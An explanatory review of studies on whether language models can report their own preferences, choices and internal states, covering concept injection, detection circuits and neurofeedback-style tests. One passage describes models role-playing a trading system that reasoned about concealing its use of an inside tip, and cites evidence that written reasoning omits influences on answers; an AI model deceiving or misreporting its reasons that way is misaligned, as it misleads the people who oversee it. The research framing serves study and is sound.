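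2. They had each model make 50 new choices for each decision-maker and used a statistical method, logistic regression, to estimate the weights behind them. These estimates correlated strongly with the intended weights (0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini), so the models had learned the preferences.
3. In separate conversations, they asked the models to imagine making such a choice and to report how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without stating a decision.

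Because the conversations were separate, the models could not read their earlier choices and work out the weights from them. The researchers also asked the original models the same questions. These models had not learned the new preferences, so if common sense were enough to infer the weights, their reports should have matched them too.

In a second round of training, the researchers gave the models the correct weights for half of the decision-makers and tested the models' reports for the other half. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had learned no special preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights estimated from the models' choices.

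| Reports tested | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Trained preferences, reported by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Trained preferences, after learning from choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Trained preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences, before practice in reporting | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after practice in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29 percent of the variation in the weights, and a correlation of 0.74 means about 55 percent. The reports may be somewhat more accurate than this, because the researchers estimated each set of weights from a limited number of choices, and errors in those estimates lower the correlation.

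The improvement for existing preferences shows that the second round did more than teach the models particular answers. It is weaker evidence of better self-knowledge, because common sense can help a model guess which cereal Jean Valjean would like and why. The practice may have taught the models to express such guesses more accurately. Researchers could test this by asking another model with the same practice to guess the first model's weights.

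#### How people compare

People do well on some versions of this task. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), people made choices and then described how they had made them. Across five studies, their accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a group of decision scientists had predicted. According to Plunkett and colleagues, the highest correlation found between people's reported and actual weights is about 0.80.

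Parents do less well at explaining how they choose schools. *Parental rights or parental wrongs* compared the weights implied by parents' choices with their ratings of each attribute's importance, and found an average correlation of 0.39. If the parents had applied their stated weights, about 16 percent of their choices would have been different.

These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People may report the influence of price or size accurately because these are plausible reasons, which Nisbett and Wilson would also expect. This can't explain the models' accuracy, because their preference weights were random. Psychologists can't easily give a person random preferences, so in this respect the experiment on models is a stricter test than most experiments on people.

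#### Stored knowledge or live monitoring?

A model could produce accurate weights by monitoring its decisions as it makes them, or it could have learned the weights as a by-product of training. Learning to choose condos with low ceilings for Macbeth might also make the model more likely to output "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings". It could then retrieve this statement the way it retrieves a fact about a character in a novel. Plunkett and colleagues accept this possibility and take no position on whether the models introspected.

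The prompt told the models to imagine making the decision while they reported the weights, but this does not show that the reports came from the decision process. A third possibility is that the models simulated a few choices internally and inferred the weights from the results.

Researchers could separate these explanations by changing how the model weighs attributes when it chooses, for example by altering the activations that make it favor low ceilings. They would first have to confirm that its choices had changed. If the reported weights changed too, this would support monitoring or simulation. If the model kept reporting the weights it had learned in training, it would be relying on stored knowledge.

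The experiment also does not establish privileged access. The original models were weak observers because they had not seen the training choices. An observer that had studied those choices could estimate the weights, as the researchers did with a regression. A stronger comparison would train GPT-4o-mini on the same examples and test whether GPT-4o reports its own small departures from the intended weights better than GPT-4o-mini can predict them.

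Even so, the experiment is good evidence that a model can know something about its preferences that was in neither the conversation nor its training text. Such knowledge can be useful even if the model doesn't get it by introspection.

### Does written reasoning reveal the causes of an answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is best treated as one cause of the answer, since the model reads it as input, and as an incomplete account of the other causes, so it does not replace separate questions about the model's reasons. Plunkett and colleagues cite *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and others, 2025) as evidence that written reasoning does not always reflect the factors that guide an answer. They add that such studies usually test whether a model mentions an influence without being asked, so an omission does not prove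 that the model could not have reported it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers more favorable evidence that a model's explanations help others predict its behavior, which shows that the explanations carry information but not that they are complete. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, illustrates how reasoning can become a cause of the answer. Two models, playing a trading system that had used an inside tip, reasoned about whether to conceal it. In about 87 percent of cases, they had already written their answer before Shkolnikov measured which answer they preferred, so the measurement partly reflected consistency with their own text.

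### A secret choice that the model never made

All of these experiments assume that the agent has made a choice or has a preference to report, but Shkolnikov shows that this assumption can fail. In one experiment, Shkolnikov showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options, told them to choose one secretly and reply only with "DONE", and later asked which option they had chosen.

A person who plays this game normally picks a number and remembers it. The models also named an option when asked, but their answers varied across the ten possibilities from one run to the next. This variation could not have come from different secret choices, because the network's activations depend only on its weights and the text so far, and every run had the same text up to "DONE". The runs must have diverged afterwards, when the software randomly picked the tokens of the answer.

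If the network had made the same secret choice in every run and could report it, it would have named the same option each time. Its answers varied, so either it had made no choice or it could not report the one it had made. In both cases, "I chose 7" was not an accurate report of an earlier decision.

For comparison, Shkolnikov told the models in the prompt what their secret choice was, for example option 8. The models assigned about 99.9 percent of the probability to that option. When the question asked for the item itself instead of its number, both models were right in all 160 cases. In another version, the software picked an option at random according to the model's own probabilities and added it to the conversation. The model's later answers matched that option about 99 percent of the time. The models could therefore keep track of a choice once it was in the text.

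The models also gave reasons that fitted an option once it had entered the conversation, even though a random draw had selected it. When the prompt supplied both a secret choice and a reason for it, they repeated that reason. This resembles choice blindness, since the models explained whatever choice was attributed to them. But the volunteers in the photograph experiment had made a different choice, whereas the models may have had no earlier choice to misreport.

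Luo and colleagues asked a model about its secret choice at different points in a guessing game. Its answer drifted, which they took as a change in what the model believed about its secret. Shkolnikov found similar drift when models had no established choice, but almost none when the prompt supplied one. The drift Luo and colleagues found may therefore have come from the model making up a new answer to each question.

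Language models might still be able to make a hidden choice. A network might represent a choice in its activations without outputting it, and a model that reasons in writing before it replies could record its choice there. The experiment shows only that the instruction to choose, followed by "DONE", does not guarantee that a choice exists.

### How to check that there is something to report

A tester should establish an agent's choice or preference by some other means before asking the agent about it. The best method depends on where the information about it would be located.

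| Where the information is | How to confirm it | Can the model read it in the conversation? |
|---|---|---|
| In the conversation | Read the transcript | Yes |
| In the weights, after training | Infer it from many separate choices | No |
| In the activations | Predict it with a probe, then alter it and check whether later behavior changes | No |

A choice that appears in the conversation is easy to verify, but the model can then read it there. Training a preference into the weights avoids this problem. Plunkett and colleagues measured the models' preferences from their choices before comparing them with the models' reports, so they knew what the preferences were.

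For a secret number, a tester could make several copies of the conversation just after "DONE", then ask for the number in one copy and whether it was greater than five in another. If the model had chosen a number and could report it, the answers should agree. Disagreement would suggest that the model was making up an answer to each question.

Consistent answers would not show that the model had already chosen a number, because a model that strongly favored 7 would also give them. The tester would therefore have to examine activations from before any question about the number. The tester could vary the earlier text, for example by reordering the options, so that the model might choose different numbers, and then check whether a probe on those activations predicts the later answers. If it does, the tester could replace the relevant activations with those from a conversation in which the probe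 had predicted a different number. If the model had really made a choice, every answer that depends on it should then match the new number, including the answer to whether the number is greater than five.

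## Detecting a concept planted in a model's activations

In concept injection, researchers add a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, to a language model's activations. They leave the text of the conversation unchanged and ask the model whether it detects anything. Because the researchers created the internal state they are asking about, they know it exists. By contrast, when a model claims to have picked a secret number, there may be no number to report. Psychologists have no comparably precise way to plant a known thought in a person.

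### How the method works

Lindsey introduced the test, and most later studies follow the same steps:

1. The researchers record the model's activations at one layer while it processes a prompt such as "Tell me about bread." They subtract the average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference is the concept vector: v = a(concept) − a(baseline).
2. They tell the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half of the trials.
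3. On injection trials, they add the vector to the residual stream at one layer: h′ = h + αv. Here h is the original activation and α is the strength of the injection.
4. They ask the model whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.
5. On control trials, they ask the same question without adding anything.

If the injection is too weak, it has no effect, and if it is too strong, the model produces gibberish. Researchers therefore try many layers and strengths and often report the combination that works best.

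Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, define four rates:

| Rate | Definition |
|---|---|
| Detection | Share of injection trials on which the model says it detects something |
| False positive | Share of control trials on which it says so |
| Introspection | Share of injection trials on which it says so and also names the right concept |
| Forced identification | Share of injection trials on which it names the right concept after the researchers have started its reply with "Yes" |

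Suppose a model outputs "yes" on 30 of 100 injection trials and also outputs the right concept on 20 of those 30. It outputs "yes" on 2 of 100 control trials. Its detection rate is 30 percent, its introspection rate is 20 percent, and its false positive rate is 2 percent.

Detection is the more informative part of the test, because a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely but does not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked whether a concept was planted. Macar and colleagues cite Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett, who warn that an intervention can produce an accurate report by a route that bypasses the state being reported. Morris and Plunkett consider detection of injected concepts the strongest existing test against this problem.

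### Claude models that report an injection

Lindsey tested nine Claude models, the newest of which was Opus 4.1, and newer models have since replaced them all. In one example, the injected vector was derived by comparing text in capital letters with ordinary text. Opus 4.1 immediately replied that it detected an injected thought, and connected it with loudness or shouting. It had not yet written anything about loudness, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output. It also described the thought as overly intense, a detail that Lindsey could not verify and thinks the model may have made up.

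Lindsey then used 50 randomly chosen words. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the concept on about 20 percent of trials with the injection at the best strength and about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the nine models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal".

Lindsey tested two simple explanations for these results. One was that the vectors make the model say "yes" to any question, but they did not increase "yes" answers to unrelated questions whose answer was "no". The other was that a bread vector makes the model likely to talk about bread, and claiming to detect an injection is the easiest way to bring it up. Lindsey therefore told Opus 4.1 that it could talk about any concept if it detected nothing. The model still reported injections on 18 percent of 50 trials.

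The ability depended on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of 50 responses suggested the model had detected the injected concept.

In another experiment, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to repeat the sentence or to name the word it was thinking about. All the models did both tasks well above chance, so the injection had not simply replaced the sentence with text about the injected concept. This is weaker evidence of introspection than success on the detection test, because the model only has to name a word.

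### Accepting someone else's word

Software can write part of a model's reply for it, which researchers call prefilling. Lindsey used prefilling to run an experiment similar to the choice blindness experiments, in which people explained choices they had not made.

The models read a sentence and had to reply with the first word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced their reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually said it was an accident. But when Lindsey went back and injected the concept of bread into the activations before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it invented a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting the same concept after the reply did not have a similar effect.

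In the photograph experiment, the experimenters changed the evidence about what a volunteer had chosen. Lindsey instead kept the written reply the same and changed the activations that came before it. The model's answer therefore depended on those earlier activations as well as on the text.

Lindsey interprets this as the model checking its earlier intention. But the injection might instead have made bread seem relevant to the preceding sentence, so that the reply fit its context better. The model could still repeat that sentence, so the injection had not overwritten it, but this doesn't rule out the subtler effect. The best layer for this experiment was just over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

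### Detecting a change without identifying it

Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the detection test on a much larger scale in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 percent of trials and Llama on 31.7 percent. These rates exclude incoherent replies.

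The models named the right concept much less often, Qwen on at most 13.9 percent of trials and Llama on at most 12.9 percent. These lower figures should be compared with Lindsey's 20 percent, which also required the right concept.

Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama. The results are therefore compatible with actual false positive rates of up to about 10 percent for Qwen and 6 percent for Llama.

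When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The other wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content of an injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "sadness" for "grief". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual without reliable access to what it is.

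Three further experiments support this view:

- The researchers started the conversation with the model apparently saying the injected word for no reason. This raised Qwen's identification rate by up to 17.7 percentage points, but its detection rate by at most 11.4.
- They stopped the injection before Qwen began to reply. Its detection rate changed little, but for injections at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
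- They measured how soon Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words for injections at one of the layers tested.

These results suggest that the model first detects a change and then guesses at its cause. A long enough injection pushes it toward the right word. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people who make up plausible causes for their choices. The comparison applies to the content of the report, but these models appear to have a real signal that something has happened, whereas Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had no reliable signal of what had influenced them.

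### Saying "yes" for the wrong reason

Lindsey's unrelated questions may have been too different from the question about injected thoughts to reveal a bias toward "yes". Lederman and Mahowald confirmed that injections rarely changed answers to ordinary factual questions. One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, to which it answered "yes" 22.7 percent of the time during injections. This may be connected with the apples.

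They then asked questions that closely resembled the real test. In one version, Qwen read a conversation with another model and had to say whether that model had received an injected thought. The researchers were injecting concepts into Qwen, so it had no evidence about the other model. At many layers, it reported an injection in the other model as often as it had in itself, which makes a "yes" at those layers poor evidence of introspection.

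At other layers, Qwen reported injections in itself more often. But at one setting, it also claimed on 29 percent of trials to feel as though it had hands. It agreed on 16.3 percent of trials that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It always agreed to these claims less often than it reported injections in itself at the same layers, so a bias toward "yes" does not explain the whole effect. The bias could still explain a substantial part of it, so a detection rate of 53.9 percent does not reliably measure the share of injections that the model truly detected.

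Lederman and Mahowald no longer consider their comparison with another model strong enough evidence that Qwen has direct access to its own state. An earlier version of their paper, titled *Dissociating Direct Access from Inference in AI Introspection*, drew that conclusion from Qwen's higher detection rate when the prompt was about itself. But the prompt about the other model was much longer. When the researchers wrote similarly long prompts about Qwen, its detection rate at early layers fell to about the same level, so prompt length had apparently caused much of the difference. A short prompt about another model still left a gap at many settings, but it used an unusual conversation format.

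According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found a similar bias in a Mistral model. Injections shifted its answers toward "yes" about equally for the introspection question and for questions such as whether 1 + 1 = 3. Godet later found above-chance detection in a task that did not use yes-or-no answers. To separate real detection from bias, researchers can use such tasks or trace how the network produces its "yes".

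### The circuit behind a "yes"

Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, took the second approach with Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts and used transcoders, which are trained to approximate part of a network's computation with many separate features, each responding to a particular pattern. They looked for features that affected whether the model answered "yes" or "no", and found a two-stage process.

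The later stage consists of "gate" features, which push the model toward "no" and are most active when nothing has been injected. The earlier stage consists of features that the researchers call evidence carriers. Each responds more strongly as the model's activations move further in a particular direction. When an injection activates enough evidence carriers, they reduce the gates' activity, and the model can answer "yes".

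Macar and colleagues tested this account by changing the features directly. Resetting the main gates on injection trials to the values they would have had without an injection reduced detection from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. Copying the gate values from injection trials into trials without an injection led the model to claim it detected something up to 25.1 percent of the time. Removing the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. The gates are therefore a cause of the model's reports, although they do not account for all of them.

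The circuit also makes it less likely that a simple bias toward "yes" explains the model's reports. If some concept vectors just pointed in a "yes" direction, reversing a vector should make the model say "no". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between them in both directions. In 23.3 percent of the pairs, the model reported an injection both times. A single "yes" direction cannot produce this result, but a circuit that responds to changes in many directions can.

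#### Where the circuit comes from

Before post-training, Gemma reported an injection about 40 percent of the time, whether or not there was one. The gates also responded much less to injections in this base model. Post-training therefore did more than teach the model to describe something it could already detect.

To find out which part of post-training mattered, the researchers examined OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to train the network to make the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The researchers then did their own training of OLMo in several ways. The table shows the detection rate minus the false positive rate, so a model that cannot tell the trials apart should score about zero.

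| Training | Detection minus false positives (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 |
| DPO applied directly to the base model | +8.4 |
| DPO with shuffled preferences | +0.6 |
| Imitating only the preferred responses | −13.5 |
| DPO with reversed preferences | −21.8 |

Learning from the contrast between good and bad responses was apparently essential for the model to detect injected concepts. The ability did not depend on the topic, since removing any one subject from the training data left it intact. Macar and colleagues did not find out why learning from such contrasts produces this ability, which nobody had trained the model for.

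Post-training also appears to hide part of the ability. When researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent at a lower injection strength, while false positives rose from 0 to 7.3 percent. In another experiment, they trained a single vector to improve the model's reports and added it on every trial. Detection of new concepts rose by about 75 percentage points without any false positives. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a model's tendency not to report what it detects, as well as its inability to detect.

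### Signals that do not reach the answer

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) looked inside a model for signs that it had detected an injected concept, even though it almost always denied this. They injected the concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B only while it processed the first exchange in a conversation, then removed the injection and asked the model about it. By then nothing was disturbing the model's activations, so it could detect the injection only through results stored from the earlier text. They had also written the model's first reply in advance, so its words gave no clue.

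With a plain question, an injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word, as if the network ended there. Near layer 60 of 64, injections made "yes" much more likely, with a probability that approached 100 percent under some prompts, but this probability fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar pattern in their larger models when those models denied an injection.

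Background information made a large difference to the final answer. When the researchers added the summary of Lindsey's paper and a text explaining how a transformer could access its earlier states, the probability of "yes" rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but only to 0.8 percent without one. Filler text of the same length had little effect with this version of the question, so the prompt's added length did not explain the increase.

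The model could often pick the injected concept from a numbered list of nine, although it never identified "cats" or "bread". With the most favorable prompt, its choices carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a possible 3.17 (log₂ 9). The order of the list changed between trials, so the model could not succeed just by repeating a word that the injection had made more likely.

This seems to conflict with the finding that detection does not depend on content. But Lederman and Mahowald point out, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept, that an injected concept can influence a model's choices without the model recognizing it as injected. Similarly, someone who had just read an article about bread might pick "bread" from a list without knowing why.

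The prompts also had unpredictable effects. The same background text lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 75.2 to 37.9 percent, below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In Qwen, injections shifted answers to some confusing factual questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points, so some of the apparent detection may come from greater uncertainty. Still, the hidden signals show that a model's denial is weak evidence that its network contains no information about an injection.

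### Finding where the injection was

Asking a model to locate an injection avoids the yes-or-no question. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave three small models a text with ten labeled words. They injected a concept at one of the words or injected nothing, and the model had to answer with a label or "none". Only the first token of the answer counted, so the model could not use its own output as a clue.

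| Model | Named the right position | Said "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. A general bias toward "yes" cannot explain these results, because it would not favor the right position. The models could not find the position of random vectors of the same size, so the size of the disturbance alone was not enough for them to locate it.

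The figures somewhat overstate typical performance, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials. Performance also depended heavily on the labels. When the digits labeling the words were in random order, Llama named a position on 87 percent of the trials without an injection.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that produced the answers. They found 32 "gate heads" in each model that influenced whether it reported a position, and one or two "router heads" that influenced which position it reported. In one test, they combined the gate heads' output from an injection at one word with the router heads' output from an injection at another. The models gave the router heads' position on about 38 to 40 percent of trials and the gate heads' position on only 3 to 5 percent. When the researchers reset the gate heads to their values without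 an injection, the models mostly output "none", even when the router heads still carried the position.

This division resembles the separation between detecting an injection and identifying its content. But the two studies' findings differ on which parts of the network matter. Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head was critical in Gemma 3 27B, and traced detection mainly to the operation that follows attention in each layer. The tasks may explain the difference, since a model that has to locate an injection must move information from one of ten positions to where it answers. Neither study shows that introspection has one general mechanism.

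Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located poorly. The two groups changed the gate heads' inputs by similar amounts, but differed more in how well the direction of the change matched what the heads respond to. Whether a model reports a change thus depends partly on whether its network has components suited to reading it.

### Which representations can a model report?

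Injected concepts are artificial, and a model that can report them may be unable to report most of what its network normally computes. In the Anthropic study *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) ask how much of this normal computation a model can report. They start by observing that people have access to only a small part of their brain's activity. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), people can describe this part, control it and use it for deliberate reasoning, but they cannot do the same with the processes that adjust their posture.

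Global workspace theory in neuroscience explains this difference by proposing that some representations become available to many processes at once, while the rest stay within specialized ones. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something that works similarly.

To find these representations, they built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the tool measures how an activation affects the model's later outputs, averaged over many contexts. This shows which concepts the activation could lead the model to put into words, even if the model does not mention them in the current conversation. The researchers call the resulting set of representations the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists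 who study the theory in people, say the J-space lies within a band of intermediate layers in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026).

The study therefore offers a way to predict which concepts a model can talk about, but it does not by itself show that the model represents those concepts as its own thoughts.

Researchers could use the tool to choose which vectors to inject. If a model detected vectors inside and outside the J-space equally well but could name only those inside it, detection would not depend on access to reportable content. Lindsey's experiment with random vectors offers weak evidence of this. Opus 4.1 reported 9 out of 100 random vectors, although they had no known meaning and had to be much larger than ordinary concept vectors.

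### Injected thought or strange prompt?

In most of these experiments, the model only has to distinguish trials with an injection from ordinary trials. Singh and colleagues point out that "someone altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are then true on the same trials. A model could therefore succeed by detecting that something is unusual, even if it would respond the same way to an odd prompt.

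They therefore added a third kind of trial, in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with a series of instructions such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. They first let the models choose between the usual answers, injection or no injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, with few false positives on ordinary control trials, but also labeled many of the manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B did so on 48.5 percent of these trials, although it reported only 10.9 percent of the real injections.

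The researchers then let the models choose between an injection, a manipulated prompt and neither. With one version of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Neither" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

Llama was almost as likely to call an injection a manipulated prompt as to identify it correctly. With the other version of the instructions, it performed close to chance and mostly chose "injection". Every model that passed the two-answer test failed this one. Singh and colleagues conclude that passing the original test does not show that a model monitors its own activations, though they do not claim that the models lack this ability.

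In the cases in the table where Llama reported any kind of intervention, it called the intervention an injection 52 percent of the time after a real injection and 38 percent of the time after a manipulated prompt. The results varied widely between concepts, and this difference is too small to show that the model can tell injections from manipulated prompts.

Two features of the experiment limit what the failure shows. First, the manipulated prompts were visible in the text, so a careful reader could have identified them without introspection. A model that misses a page of instructions to obsess about sushi may be bad at the task in general. Second, the researchers chose the layer at which each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. An injection so close to the input may affect the network much as a change in the text would. Lindsey's best results came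 from injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. A fairer test would use later layers and first confirm that the model can recognize a manipulated prompt.

The prompt matters too. Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection in the two-answer test. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found only weak detection when they asked this model a plain question, but its accuracy rose to 79 to 94 percent when they added any of their background texts.

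#### What the circuits add

The circuit studies answer part of the objection. They show that reports of injections depend on specific internal components, which respond to changes in many directions and do more than measure the overall size of the activations. The crudest alternative, a rule that prints "my activations were altered" when that size passes some threshold, therefore describes these models poorly.

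But the same evidence also fits well with a general anomaly detector, which would likely have evidence carriers that respond to many kinds of change and gates that combine their signals into a single decision. Some of the carriers that Macar and colleagues found respond to interjections and abrupt transitions in ordinary text. This suggests that the network may have adapted features for surprising language to detect a surprising internal state.

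Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can itself be introspection if the report meets Lindsey's criteria. Singh and colleagues also want evidence of a second-order representation, and suggest checking whether the network uses the information for anything else, such as expressing less confidence in an answer. None of the circuit studies has tested this.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the word. The studies support the modest claim that some models contain a signal that their processing has been disturbed, and that this signal can cause them to generate a report of the disturbance. The term "injected thought" comes from the prompt, and the model's account of which concept was planted is often a guess.

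One could combine the two lines of work by recording the gates while a model reads Singh's manipulated prompts. If the prompts turn down the same gates as an injection does, the circuit responds to anomalies in general. If the gates stay active and the model still reports an injection, it is using a different mechanism, and its mistakes about prompts would be little evidence of how it detects injections.

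## Neurofeedback as a test of reading and controlling internal states

In neurofeedback, a person sees a live measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it. Researchers have adapted the method to language models to test whether a model can report its activations and whether it can control them. In neurofeedback, unlike in concept injection, researchers don't edit the activations, so the method tests states that arise when a model processes ordinary text.

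### Decoded neurofeedback in people

The closest human counterpart is decoded neurofeedback, in which a classifier converts brain activity into a score. Aoki and colleagues describe how an experiment on people's liking for faces typically works:

1. The experimenters train a classifier to predict from a person's brain activity how much they like a face.
2. The person looks at a face and a circle on a screen. The experimenters ask them to make the circle as large as possible but don't explain what determines its size.
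3. The classifier converts the person's brain activity into a score, and the circle grows or shrinks with the score.
4. Over many trials, the person learns by trial and error to produce activity that enlarges the circle.
5. The experimenters check whether the brain activity has changed and whether the person now rates previously neutral faces as more attractive.

The person can't succeed just by doing what the experimenters seem to want, because nothing on the screen reveals what the score measures. But people learn this control implicitly, so success does not show that they can describe the brain state they are producing.

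### Labels made from a model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback to Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. They used sentences in which someone describes a moral or immoral action. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer across all the tokens, then calculated a score and a label:

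a = w · h̄

label = 1 if a is at least θ, otherwise 0

Here h̄ is the average activation, w is a direction in the space of possible activations, and θ is the median score, so the two labels are equally common.

One of the directions came from a probe that separates moral sentences from immoral ones. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much of the variation in the activations they account for, from most to least. Most of these components have no obvious meaning.

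The model saw up to 256 sentences with their labels, which the prompt described as scores for "the activation of your brain". It then did one of three tasks:

- **Reporting:** predict the label of a new sentence.
- **Explicit control:** write a new sentence that fits a given label.
- **Implicit control:** aim for a given label while the researchers supply the sentence, so that the model can change only how it processes the words.

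The models predicted the labels better as they saw more examples. They did best with the morality direction, and better with early components than with late ones. A classifier with full access to the activations did much better than the models, so the models used only part of the available information.

To measure control, the researchers compared the scores when the model aimed for label 1 and label 0:

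d = (average score for label 1 − average score for label 0) / standard deviation

The models could shift their scores in both control tasks, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence. Prompts aimed at one of the first 32 components usually changed that component more than the others on average, but prompts aimed at the 128th or later components did not. Li and colleagues conclude that a model can control only a small part of its activation space. Even this control was imprecise, because prompts aimed at other directions often moved an early component more than prompts aimed at that component did.

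People and animals can learn to control single neurons. Li and colleagues point out that this usually takes hours or days of training, which allows lasting changes in the connections between neurons. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the models had to learn from the examples in the prompt.

### Can a reader of the sentence guess the label?

If kind actions are labeled 1 and cruel ones 0, any competent reader can label a new sentence or write one that fits a given label. A model could do the same without access to its activations. Li and colleagues do not claim that their tasks reveal abilities beyond ordinary learning from examples.

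Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with two controls, using Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. In one, they randomly shuffled the moral labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, but that direction no longer corresponded to morality. A model with access to its activations could in principle still learn to report this direction, but the models' accuracy fell to near the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always giving the more common label.

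In the other control, which concerned the principal components, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the average of the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer processes them. This average contains information about the words but not about their order or what the network computed from them. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the models did.

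These controls show that a model can succeed at the reporting task without privileged access, but they do not show that models lack it. The shuffled direction may have little to do with what the network normally computes, and Li and colleagues had found that some directions are much harder to report than others. The classifier's success also does not prove that the models used the same cues as the classifier. Singh and colleagues accept that another version of the task might require privileged access.

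### Predicting which answer dominates

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) derived its labels in a more complicated way. It gave models prompts that conflicted with what they had learned. One prompt states that, according to Encyclopedia Britannica, Fiat manufactured the Infiniti QX, then asks who manufactured it. The correct answer is Nissan.

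The researchers measured how strongly each answer was present in the activations while the model reasoned about the question. They copied an activation into a separate run of the same model, where it replaced the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to mention Nissan, they counted the activation as containing that answer. The belief dominance of an answer b is the share of activations that contain it:

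BD(b) = (1 / (n · L)) · Σ ψ(h, b)

Here ψ is 1 if the model mentions b after receiving activation h and 0 otherwise. The sum covers n positions in the text and L layers. If the model mentioned "Nissan" for 300 of 1,000 activations, the belief dominance of "Nissan" would be 0.3.

They sorted these values into low, medium and high, showed the model 30 labeled questions, and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues then trained classifiers on just the input embeddings of two names from each question, such as "Infiniti QX" and "Fiat". The table shows how often each was right on the factual questions.

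| Label to predict | Llama 70B | Classifier for Llama | Gemma 3 27B | Classifier for Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance of the true answer | 46% | 50% | 48% | 57% |
| Dominance of the false answer | 54% | 55% | 42% | 50% |

Random guessing among three labels would be right 33 percent of the time, but the labels were not equally common, so always guessing the most common one could do better. In a second task, where the models had to decide what a pronoun referred to, Gemma scored 39 to 43 percent and Llama only 34 to 35 percent.

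Singh and colleagues suspect that simple properties of the names, such as how common they are, explain much of the models' success on factual questions. But they trained their classifiers on 450 questions and gave the models only 30 examples. The comparison therefore shows that the names contain enough information to predict the labels, but not that an observer with the same 30 examples would do as well as the models.

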